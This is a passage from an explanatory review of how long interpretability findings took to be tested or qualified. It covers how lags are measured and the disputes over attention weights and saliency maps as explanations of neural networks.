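# How long interpretability findings took to be revised or qualified

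## What counts as a claim, a test and a revision

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes almost entirely from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A network may label a photograph correctly without giving a reason for the label. Researchers have therefore developed methods for extracting reasons, and other researchers have checked whether those reasons match what the networks compute. They have closely checked five families of claims: attention weights as explanations, saliency maps that highlight the important pixels of an image, causal tracing of facts inside a language model, contrast-consistent search for what a language model represents as true, and the features that sparse autoencoders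 pick out. To date each claim and its check, and so measure the time between them, we must first decide what the claim was and what would count as testing it.

### Inside a language model

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, sums the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The list a layer outputs for a particular input is called an activation, and it changes with the input.

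Language models operate on tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as whole words or smaller word pieces. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token position has its own activation and each layer updates that activation in two steps. First an attention block brings in information from other positions. Then an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as a feedforward block) transforms each position separately, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) credits the MLP blocks with most of the work of extracting features from the text. If x is the activation at one position, a layer does this:

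x′ = x + Attention(x and the activations at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The plus signs mean that both blocks add to the running total without overwriting it. The final prediction is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how large any one of them was. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) base much of their survey, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, on this property.

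An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head computes one positive number for that position and one for each earlier position. These numbers, called attention weights, add up to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. Despite their name, they are activations rather than weights in the sense above, because the head computes them anew for each input.

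A language model's activations contain too many numbers to inspect by eye. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers at every token position. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers, counting only one activation per layer and position.

A linear probe is among the simplest tools for reading information from a model's activations. The researcher collects sentences with known labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, runs the model on them and records the activation x at some layer. A linear classifier then learns a list of numbers w and a constant b such that w·x + b is above zero for the positive reviews and below zero for the negative ones. Since w has as many entries as x, it can be pictured as a direction in the space of activations, and the further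 an activation lies along that direction, the higher its score. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the label can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model's later layers use it. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore classes probing as a correlational method.

Researchers test whether a model uses information by intervening on its computation. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and observe the output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing an MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

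### What the papers assert

Some interpretability papers claim that a part of the input mattered, for instance that the word "dreadful" drove a negative rating. Others claim that a component has a particular function, such as a layer that stores facts about cities or a head that copies names. Still others claim that a direction in activation space represents a concept such as politeness or truth. Ferrando and colleagues make a similar distinction, separating methods that locate the inputs or components behind a prediction from methods that decode what an activation contains.

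Each of these statements has a modest reading and an ambitious one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the readings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals. For example, if a probe can predict a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests from the activations at some layer, that is an association. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested, that is the effect of an intervention. Whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it in fact complied with is a counterfactual question, and answering it takes further assumptions about what else stays fixed. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish a claim of the next kind. Other components might also have had the same effect as the patched one, so a successful patch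 cannot show that the patched component is *the* mechanism.

The wording of a paper can often be read in more than one way. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and judged that between 47% and 54% used language stronger than the method supports, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. Language models annotated the claims under human supervision, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong a given wording was, so the percentage is rough. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking it as a sign that the findings are unreliable, since many researchers write "encodes" when they mean "can be decoded from". That is a fair defence of the researchers, but the ambiguity makes claims harder to date. Readers who take such wording as shorthand will disagree with those who take it as an assertion about the model's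 computation, both about when anyone first made the claim and about whether a later experiment tested it.

The ambitious readings all imply that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performs. A plausible explanation, even one that every reader finds sensible, may describe nothing that happens in the network.

### Which experiments are tests

A direct test of an interpretability claim is an experiment that somebody designed to check the claim and that could have come out against it. This applies the standard in *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020), which defines a replication as a study for which any outcome counts as evidence about the earlier claim, so agreement has to raise confidence in the claim and disagreement has to lower it. The definition drops the usual requirement that the second study repeat the procedure of the first. Plenty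 of follow-up work on a method doesn't meet this standard. A researcher who applies the method to a new dataset and prints the convincing examples adds some support, but a few odd examples would seldom have led anyone to give the method up.

A common test design uses a null model, a system known to lack the thing sought. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. The paper's language-model counterpart to the fish is BERT, a well-known transformer, with random weights instead of trained ones. When this untrained network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still predict their sentiment from its activations with some success. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, so the probe was presumably picking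 up traces of the input words that remained in the activations. If a report cites a probe's accuracy on a trained network as evidence of what the network learned in training, comparison with an untrained network tests that claim, because similar accuracy would remove the claim's support and much lower accuracy would strengthen it.

### Starting and stopping the clock

A lag is the time from the first public statement of a claim to some later event, so the figure means little unless that event is specified. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients and found few of them comparable. Three studies all arrived at 17 years but measured different things. One measured the time from original research to use in practice, another measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and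 the third traced advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of papers.

For an interpretability claim, the count can reasonably start at either the method's first paper or the first explicit claim that the method explains the model. The first paper is easy to date, but it may have introduced the method for some other purpose or offered it as a visual aid. The explicit claim can come later and from different people. In that case, counting from the first paper includes months in which there was nothing to refute. Starting at the explicit claim avoids this problem but requires judging which sentence was explicit enough.

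The clock can stop at four places:

- the first doubt, meaning the earliest public text that questions the claim, with or without new experiments;
- the first direct test;
- a published reply from the people who made or defend the claim;
- a visible change in practice, as when the authors reword their documentation or users switch to another method.

An invented case shows how much the measured delay depends on which events count as the claim, the test and the revision. In March 2020 a team publishes a method for finding directions in a language model's activations. In January 2021 the team announces that the model represents politeness with one of these directions. A blog post in May 2021 points out that the polite sentences in the team's data were also longer than the rude ones. In November 2021 another group publishes an experiment with sentences of equal length. The original team replies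 in March 2022, and in September 2022 it removes the label "politeness" from its software.

| Clock stops at | From the method's first paper (March 2020) | From the explicit claim (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubt (May 2021) | 14 months | 4 months |
| First direct test (November 2021) | 20 months | 10 months |
| Published reply (March 2022) | 24 months | 14 months |
| Change in practice (September 2022) | 30 months | 20 months |

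Depending on which events they counted, a critic of the field could report 30 months and a defender 4, both using correct dates. For most purposes, the most informative figure is the 10 months between the explicit claim and the first direct test. Doubts are easy to raise, and some appear within days of any prominent paper. Changes in practice matter most to users but are the hardest to date to the month.

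Psychologists have used citation counts to look for changes in how researchers use a finding after it fails to replicate, and these changes may be slight. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers whose findings had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations ran 14% lower afterwards than they otherwise would have, with the gap widening over the years. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, compared failed with successful replications across 98 articles and found a drop of only 5% to 9%, too small to distinguish from no drop. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. Citations are a crude measure, since some of them are critical, and Clark and colleagues could not rule out other causes for the decline. Still, both results count against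 assuming that researchers change how they use a finding as soon as a test of it appears.

### Refutation and qualification

If the November 2021 experiment found that the politeness direction did not separate polite from rude sentences of the same length, it would refute the claim, because the direction would have been tracking length all along. If the direction still separated polite from rude letters but failed on chat messages, the claim would hold for letters, and the test would qualify it by narrowing where it applies. A test can also qualify what a claim means, as when a direction predicts politeness well but changing it does not change how polite the model's replies are.

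A failed replication that seems to refute a claim may later turn out only to qualify it. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, whose experiment on frog hearts suggested that nerves signal with chemicals. Loewi and others later failed to repeat it. Much later, researchers worked out that the original frogs had been winter frogs, and that the hearts of summer frogs are far less sensitive to the chemical. The claim was right, and the failures that had looked like refutations for years reflected a condition under which the effect is hard to see. Nosek and Errington conclude that one can never be certain that an original result was a false positive, although repeated failures may narrow the conditions in which it could hold until the claim is no longer useful. Any date given for a refutation is therefore provisional. The date of a test is firmer, because reinterpreting the result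 does not change it.

### The claims nobody tested

A lag runs from the date of a claim to the date of its test, so an untested claim is left out of any list of lags, however old it is. Suppose there are ten claims, all three years old. Four were tested directly, after 6, 8, 10 and 12 months, and the other six have not been tested. The average lag on the list is 9 months. If the other six were all tested tomorrow, the average over all ten would be just over 25 months. If they are never tested, an average over all ten can't be calculated.

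Proportions like these are plausible. Da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, searched for replications of 89 clinical studies with more than 2,000 citations each and found eligible replications for 24. Their criteria were strict, so some of the other 65 may have had weaker checks. In earlier surveys that they summarise, the share of unchallenged studies was 24% for highly cited clinical research, 48% for highly cited psychiatry, and 58% for critical care research in high-profile journals.

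Recent claims can also make revision look faster than it is, because they have had no time to show a long lag. Bozzo, Bali and colleagues (2017), in *Retractions in cancer research*, searched for retracted papers in August 2015. Papers from before 1995 had taken almost 24 years on average to be retracted, those from 1995 to 2004 had taken 7.3 years, and those from 2005 to 2014 only 2.3. Bozzo and colleagues read this as a trend towards faster retraction, but part of the difference arises because a paper from 2012 could not have shown a lag of more than about three and a half years. Giving every paper the same window reduces this problem. *Temporal Trends, Characteristics, and Citations of Retracted Articles in Cardiovascular Medicine* used a five-year follow-up for its trend test and still found that recent papers were retracted faster. Without such a window, a newer interpretability method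 can seem to have been corrected quickly only because it is new.

Researchers also do not pick claims to test at random, as the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* notes of a database with more than 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications. A claim that many people rely on, or that looks too good to be true, is plausibly tested sooner than an obscure one. The five families of interpretability claims are all prominent and have all been tested, so they do not show how long an ordinary claim about the inside of a network takes to be tested, or whether it is tested at all.

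## Attention weights as explanations, 2014 to 2019 and after

Attention was introduced to improve machine translation and only later used to explain models. The neural translation systems of 2014 used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry an activation forward from each word to the next. One network compressed the source sentence into a single vector and a second generated the translation from that vector, so long sentences were translated poorly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a vector for every source word and gave the second network a new mixture of these vectors for each word it generated. On English-to-French translation, their system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the same kind of network without attention scored 17.82.

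### A weighted average with visible weights

The mixture is a weighted average. Let h_j be the vector for source word j. Before writing word i of the translation, the system computes a score e_ij for how well position j matches the current state of the translation, converts the scores into weights α_ij, and averages:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The exponentials keep every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The model then uses the average c_i when choosing the next word.

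The weights looked like a ready explanation because there is one for each source word, the model produces them with every prediction, and they can be shown as a heatmap over the sentence. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it put its weight on "Area" while writing "zone" and then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. Bahdanau and colleagues took the weights to show which source words mattered more for each French word, and they found the patterns in line with their intuition. Intuition is a fair check for translation, because anyone who knows both languages knows roughly which words correspond, but there is no such correspondence between a film review and its rating.

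Five months later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied attention to image captioning and explicitly used it to explain the model's output. They listed among their contributions a way to "gain insight and interpret the results" by plotting where in the picture the weight fell as the network wrote each word. They also used the plots to understand mistakes, such as a caption about a man wearing "a hat and a hat on a skateboard". In August 2016, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, extended the claim to medicine. They trained a model on the records of 263,000 patients, used attention to identify influential past visits and diagnoses, and called the result clinically interpretable.

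In December 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky wrote the sentence that critics later quoted most prominently. Their paper, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks such as translation or summarisation, where the model aligns inputs with outputs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quoted this as the commonly held view but omitted the condition, then tested mostly classifiers and left translation out. They were therefore criticising a broader claim than Li and colleagues had made. Others had made the broader claim, as the medical example shows, and Jain and Wallace admitted in a footnote that one of them had made a similar claim himself.

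### Different weights, same answer

Attention heatmaps can mislead because different weights can produce the same result. Suppose two tokens have the same vector h. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9h + 0.1h = h, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.1h + 0.9h = h. The heatmap highlights a different token in each case, but every later step of the computation receives the same input.

Different attention weights can produce the same prediction even when the tokens' vectors differ. In a classifier that chooses between two labels, the final layer in effect turns each token's vector into one number, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those numbers. Say three words in a review have the numbers −6, −4 and −2, where a negative number counts towards a bad review. Putting all the weight on the second word gives −4, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third, so two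 heatmaps with no word in common give identical predictions.

In February 2019, Jain and Wallace posted the first direct test of whether trained models behave like this on real text. They trained models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries, questions about short texts, and sentence pairs in which one sentence may or may not follow from the other. Each model had an encoder that turned words into vectors, a single attention layer, and a final layer that produced the answer. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards.

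If high weights mark the words responsible for a prediction, attention should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with two. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much deleting the word changes the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradient ranged from −0.02 on one question-answering task to 0.49 on tweets that report a side effect. For attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.47. For negative sentences in one of the film-review sets, the τ between attention and gradient was 0.34, which means the two agreed on the order of about 67% of word pairs, compared with 50% by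 chance.

Poor agreement between two measures does not show which is wrong, and Jain and Wallace said they did not treat gradients as ground truth. But they found that gradient and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Agreement also depended heavily on the encoder. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, the average τ between attention and gradient rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

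The likely reason is that a recurrent encoder mixes words together before the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that is only 80% "movie", with the other 20% coming from "the" and "good". A high weight on that vector is therefore partly a weight on those other words.

In the second half of the study, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, leaving the trained model and its word vectors as they were. First they randomly shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even where one word had originally held most of the weight. Then they searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, or a question-answering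 model's by no more than 0.05. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights placed on entirely different words. The difference was often close to that maximum. In one hostile film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01, a confident negative, with both.

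There were exceptions, such as patients whom the model classed as diabetic. Moving the attention changed the prediction for them, probably because a few words in the record nearly determine the answer. Jain and Wallace soon narrowed their conclusion. The first version of their paper used only recurrent encoders but drew a conclusion about attention in general. The version in the proceedings of a June 2019 conference added the simpler encoders and restricted the main finding to recurrent ones, but kept the sweeping title.

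### A gentler test with a similar result

The encoder could be partly responsible for the results of these experiments, since attention can only weigh the vectors it receives. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (June 2019), Serrano and Smith therefore tested only whether attention ranks those vectors correctly, regardless of which words they represent. They used topic and star-rating classifiers with five or ten possible labels, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the decision changed.

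Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence that attention indicates importance. But for the models that attend over sentences, in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of rank until the decision flipped, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In every model with an encoder, texts where a gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered texts where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and should not be used to justify a decision. They limited this conclusion to text classification and warned that models with several attention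 heads might behave differently.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in August 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*, having already made the argument in a blog post. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substitute weights. A trained network computes its attention with parameters learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce such weights. The average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and it is unsurprising that many different weightings of 179 numbers give the same total.

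"Attention is not not Explanation" also disputes what counts as an explanation. It argues that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second account of a prediction does not make the first one false. This is right, but it helps less if the two accounts are incompatible. A reader who learns that the model makes the same prediction whether its attention is on "waste" or "was" has learned little about why it classified the film review as negative.

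Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests for deciding when attention weights can be used as explanations, and ran them on LSTM classifiers. The simplest replaces the learned weights with equal ones and retrains the model. If the model performs just as well, attention was unnecessary and the learned weights explain nothing. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets, since shuffling the weights was unlikely to matter there. On the diabetes records, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

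Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed much the same on short film-review sentences but varied widely on the records of patients without diabetes. This makes the odd weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

The most direct answer to Jain and Wallace was to train an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while keeping its attention far from the original's. If the original model's predictions and attention are ŷ_b and α_b, and the adversary's are ŷ_a and α_a, training minimises

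TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the distance between predictions, KL measures the difference between attention weights, and λ sets how hard to push the attention apart. On all four remaining datasets this produced models whose attention differed from the original by 0.41 to 0.51 on the Jensen–Shannon scale and whose F1 stayed within 0.01 of the original's. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention can accompany the same predictions, even in a properly trained model. They had exaggerated how different, since on most datasets pushing the attention further apart came at a growing cost in matching predictions.

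In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze a set of attention weights and gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. Good weights should help this network identify the important words. The table gives the F1 scores, with the original LSTM for comparison.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
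| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

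The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself on every dataset. It did badly with the adversary's weights on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter inferred that ordinary attention captures some real information about which words matter, and that adversarial weights are not equally good alternatives.

The first inference is sound. The second depends on what the weights are supposed to explain. An adversary has its own recurrent encoder, which can move information between positions, so its attention may work well with its own vectors and still be useless to a network that lacks them. The test shows that trained attention tends to find informative words, but not that the attention map matches the computation that particular LSTM used to reach its answer. The adversaries in the bottom row had also moved further from the original than the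 ones described above, with divergences of 0.58 to 0.65, which makes the comparison somewhat harsh on them.

### Faithful or plausible

By the end of 2019 the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They illustrate the difference with an imagined system that forecasts rain. An explanation citing air pressure and clouds is plausible. But if the system actually bases its forecast on the anger of the god of thunder, that is the faithful explanation, and the designer needs to know it.

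Jain and Wallace did not use human judges, so their results don't count against attention maps as plausible explanations. Earlier checks had mostly compared attention with human judgment. Bahdanau and colleagues compared the weights with their own intuition, and Jain and Wallace cite a 2016 study by Pappas and Popescu-Belis that found a correlation between human and model attention. Such agreement is encouraging, but a model can give high weight to sensible words and still base its output on something else.

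Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial attention exists for some tasks, and they conceded that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. The concession matters most where people most wanted explanations, such as in medicine. A doctor who reads that a model relied on a particular hospital visit will assume that the model did so, and a heatmap that is plausible but not faithful would mislead the doctor.

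### Repairs and later use

Part of the original case against attention later weakened. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including hundreds whose order is unimportant. In *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance* (January 2020), Neely and Schouten used a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero, and compared rankings only over the words with nonzero weights. On two film-review datasets, the average τ between attention and the gradient was then 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.23 to 0.34 for the same models over all words. However, the agreement varied a lot from text to text and depended on how the model computes its attention scores. With scaled dot-product attention, a common alternative, the average on the shorter reviews was only 0.26 for one class and 0.03 for the other.

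Other researchers tried to fix the attention mechanism. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to guide attention during training, to make it sparse, and to correct the raw weights for the size of the vectors they multiply. Size matters because a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less to the average than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. The review also reports a more sceptical response from Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about attention's faithfulness when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist.

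Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided the dispute over rival importance measures by studying tasks in which the right answer depends on only one small part of the input, which let them define interpretable attention objectively. They found that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention fails to identify the relevant part, and that methods encouraging sparse attention helped. Their result is harder to dismiss than a low correlation with gradients because it does not assume that another explanation method is correct.

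These findings do not automatically apply to current language models. The 2019 experiments mostly concerned recurrent networks with one or two attention layers, whereas a transformer has many layers with several heads in each, so a heatmap from one head covers a small part of the computation. Neely and Schouten cite work by Baan and colleagues, who found that over half of the heads in a summarisation model could be removed before performance changed significantly. A head with a tidy pattern may therefore have little effect on performance.

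Some applied work still uses attention maps as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and uses attention over the case's sentences to explain the prediction. The paper recounts the 2019 dispute, agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, and then tests the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest attention and checking how the predictions change. It is sensible to use attention to select the sentences and removal to provide the evidence. As in Serrano and Smith's experiment, the change is most informative when compared with the effect of removing other sentences.

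### How long the test took

Jain and Wallace published the first direct test in February 2019, 53 months after Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the method in September 2014 and 48 months after Xu and colleagues explicitly claimed in February 2015 that attention weights were explanatory. The two figures are close because researchers read the weights as explanations almost from the start. Xu and colleagues' image captioning may be too different from the text classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested. The medical model of August 2016 is a better match, and counting from there gives 30 months.

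Nobody seems to have run such a test earlier. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal evaluation, and *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) also names them as the first to explore how well attention explains predictions. Doubts had appeared about two years before the direct test, however. Serrano and Smith cite a 2017 paper by Koehn and Knowles, who noticed that recurrent encoders in translation systems can shift a word's signal so that attention lands one word away from where it should. Translation was the task for which the weights had looked most trustworthy.

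The reply took only six months. A change in practice is much harder to date. Some researchers were already modifying attention in 2019, while others still present its weights as explanations, now sometimes with a removal test.

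## Saliency maps and the randomization tests, 2013 to 2018 and after

A saliency map is the image-classifier counterpart of an attention heatmap. It is a picture the size of the input in which the brightest pixels are supposedly the ones that mattered most to the prediction. Unlike attention weights, it comes from a separate calculation, usually one that works backwards from the output to the pixels, and different calculations can give very different maps for the same prediction. Since nobody knew what the right map looked like, researchers often judged the methods by how clear their pictures were. One of the methods with the clearest pictures later turned out to produce almost the same picture for a network with random weights.

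### The gradient and its sharper successors

The basic method dates from December 2013. An image classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the simplest possible classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but close to any given image I₀ it behaves approximately like one:

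S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the gradient of the score. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.05, the gradient for that pixel is 5. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. The whole map can be computed in a single backward pass through the network.

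Simonyan and colleagues presented the map as a ranking of pixels by their influence on the score. They also expected the influential pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their entry from the year before, which had been trained on marked object locations, had an error rate of 50.0% on the same data. The 2013 result was good for a network trained only on class labels, but it supports the claim about location more than the claim about influence, since a map can cover a dog without showing which parts of the dog the network used.

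Gradient maps are also noisy and hard to read. In December 2014, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mostly about simpler network designs, proposed a sharper alternative that they named Guided Backpropagation. It changes how the backward pass treats ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here are three such units with invented numbers:

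| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input during the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient arriving from the layer above | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Passed down by ordinary backpropagation | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Passed down by Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 2 was off, so a tiny change to its input has no effect and both methods pass down zero. Unit 1 was on, but Guided Backpropagation discards its gradient because the unit counts against the class. Suppose a pixel feeds units 1 and 3, each with a weight of 1. Its true gradient is −4 + 1 = −3, so brightening it would lower the score, but Guided Backpropagation gives it +1, showing it as support for the class. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. They offered the method as a way to see which part of an image most activates a neuron, and its pictures were much cleaner.

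Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in October 2016, works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier outputs a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the grids up and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a blurry patch over the region that favoured the class. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this patch by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to recover fine detail.

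Users often assume that saliency maps do more than tend to highlight the right object. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou observed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that people in medicine and finance often treat the maps as causal, believing, for example, that a model classed a tumour as malignant *because of* the highlighted area.

### Earlier doubts

The first doubt appeared in September 2016, when Mahendran and Vedaldi questioned in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* whether these pictures describe the neurons they are supposed to. The backward pass depends on the neuron it starts from and on a record of the forward pass, such as which ReLU units were on. They kept this record fixed and changed the starting point from the most active neuron to a random one, and then to a random mixture of all the neurons. In deep layers, the pictures barely changed. This held for the plain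 gradient, the older deconvolutional network method, and a hybrid of the two that follows the same rule as Guided Backpropagation.

They concluded that the pictures mainly reflect the record of the forward pass and are poor descriptions of individual neurons. This directly contradicts Springenberg and colleagues, who had offered the method as a way to describe individual neurons. The maps could still pick out whatever object stood in the foreground. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate objects from backgrounds, the result overlapped with the true outlines by 57% for gradient maps and 56% for the hybrid, compared with 46% when they started the same procedure from a fixed blob.

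Two papers from late 2017 raised other problems. In October, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that saliency maps can change drastically while the image looks the same and the predicted label stays the same. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. (Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.) When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 units of brightness, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. With a deliberately chosen change to the pixels, they moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

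Ghorbani and colleagues added that this does not show the methods to be broken. The gradient may correctly measure the network's sensitivity at both images, in which case the sensitivity itself changes abruptly between them. A doctor who relies on the map has a problem either way, but the experiment does not test the map's faithfulness to the network.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, November 2017) compared saliency maps from two networks that always give the same answers, so any difference between the maps had to come from the saliency method. The first network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the second classified the same digits with values from −1 to 0. If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on a pixel, subtracting 1 from the pixel takes 0.5 off the neuron's input, and adding 0.5 to the neuron's bias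 restores it. The second network could therefore keep the first one's weights and differ only in its biases. Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another popular method, gave different maps, because a black pixel with a gradient of 3 scores 3 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 3 × (−1) = −3 in the second. Integrated Gradients gave matching maps with some reference images but not with others. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps whichever reference they used.

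Guided Backpropagation passed this test because its map depends only on the network's weights and on which units are on, and neither had changed. The next paper showed that a method can pass for this reason even if its maps reveal little about the prediction.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

In May 2018, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that for a simple untrained network, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image. The network has one layer of many filters with random weights, followed by a layer that adds up their outputs to give the class scores. Take one small patch y of the image. Filter i, with weights w_i, is on for this patch if w_i·y > 0. If v_i is the weight that connects the filter to the class score, the backward pass assigns the patch

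- Σ v_i w_i with the ordinary gradient, and
- Σ max(v_i, 0) w_i with Guided Backpropagation,

where both sums run over the filters that are on. Those filters are random except that each has a positive product with y, so on average they point in the direction of y. Guided Backpropagation adds them with coefficients that are never negative, so the random parts cancel and something proportional to y remains. In the ordinary sum, positive and negative values of v_i are equally common, the common direction cancels too, and only noise is left. Repeating this for every patch redraws the whole picture, whichever class one asks about. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters suffice for a close copy.

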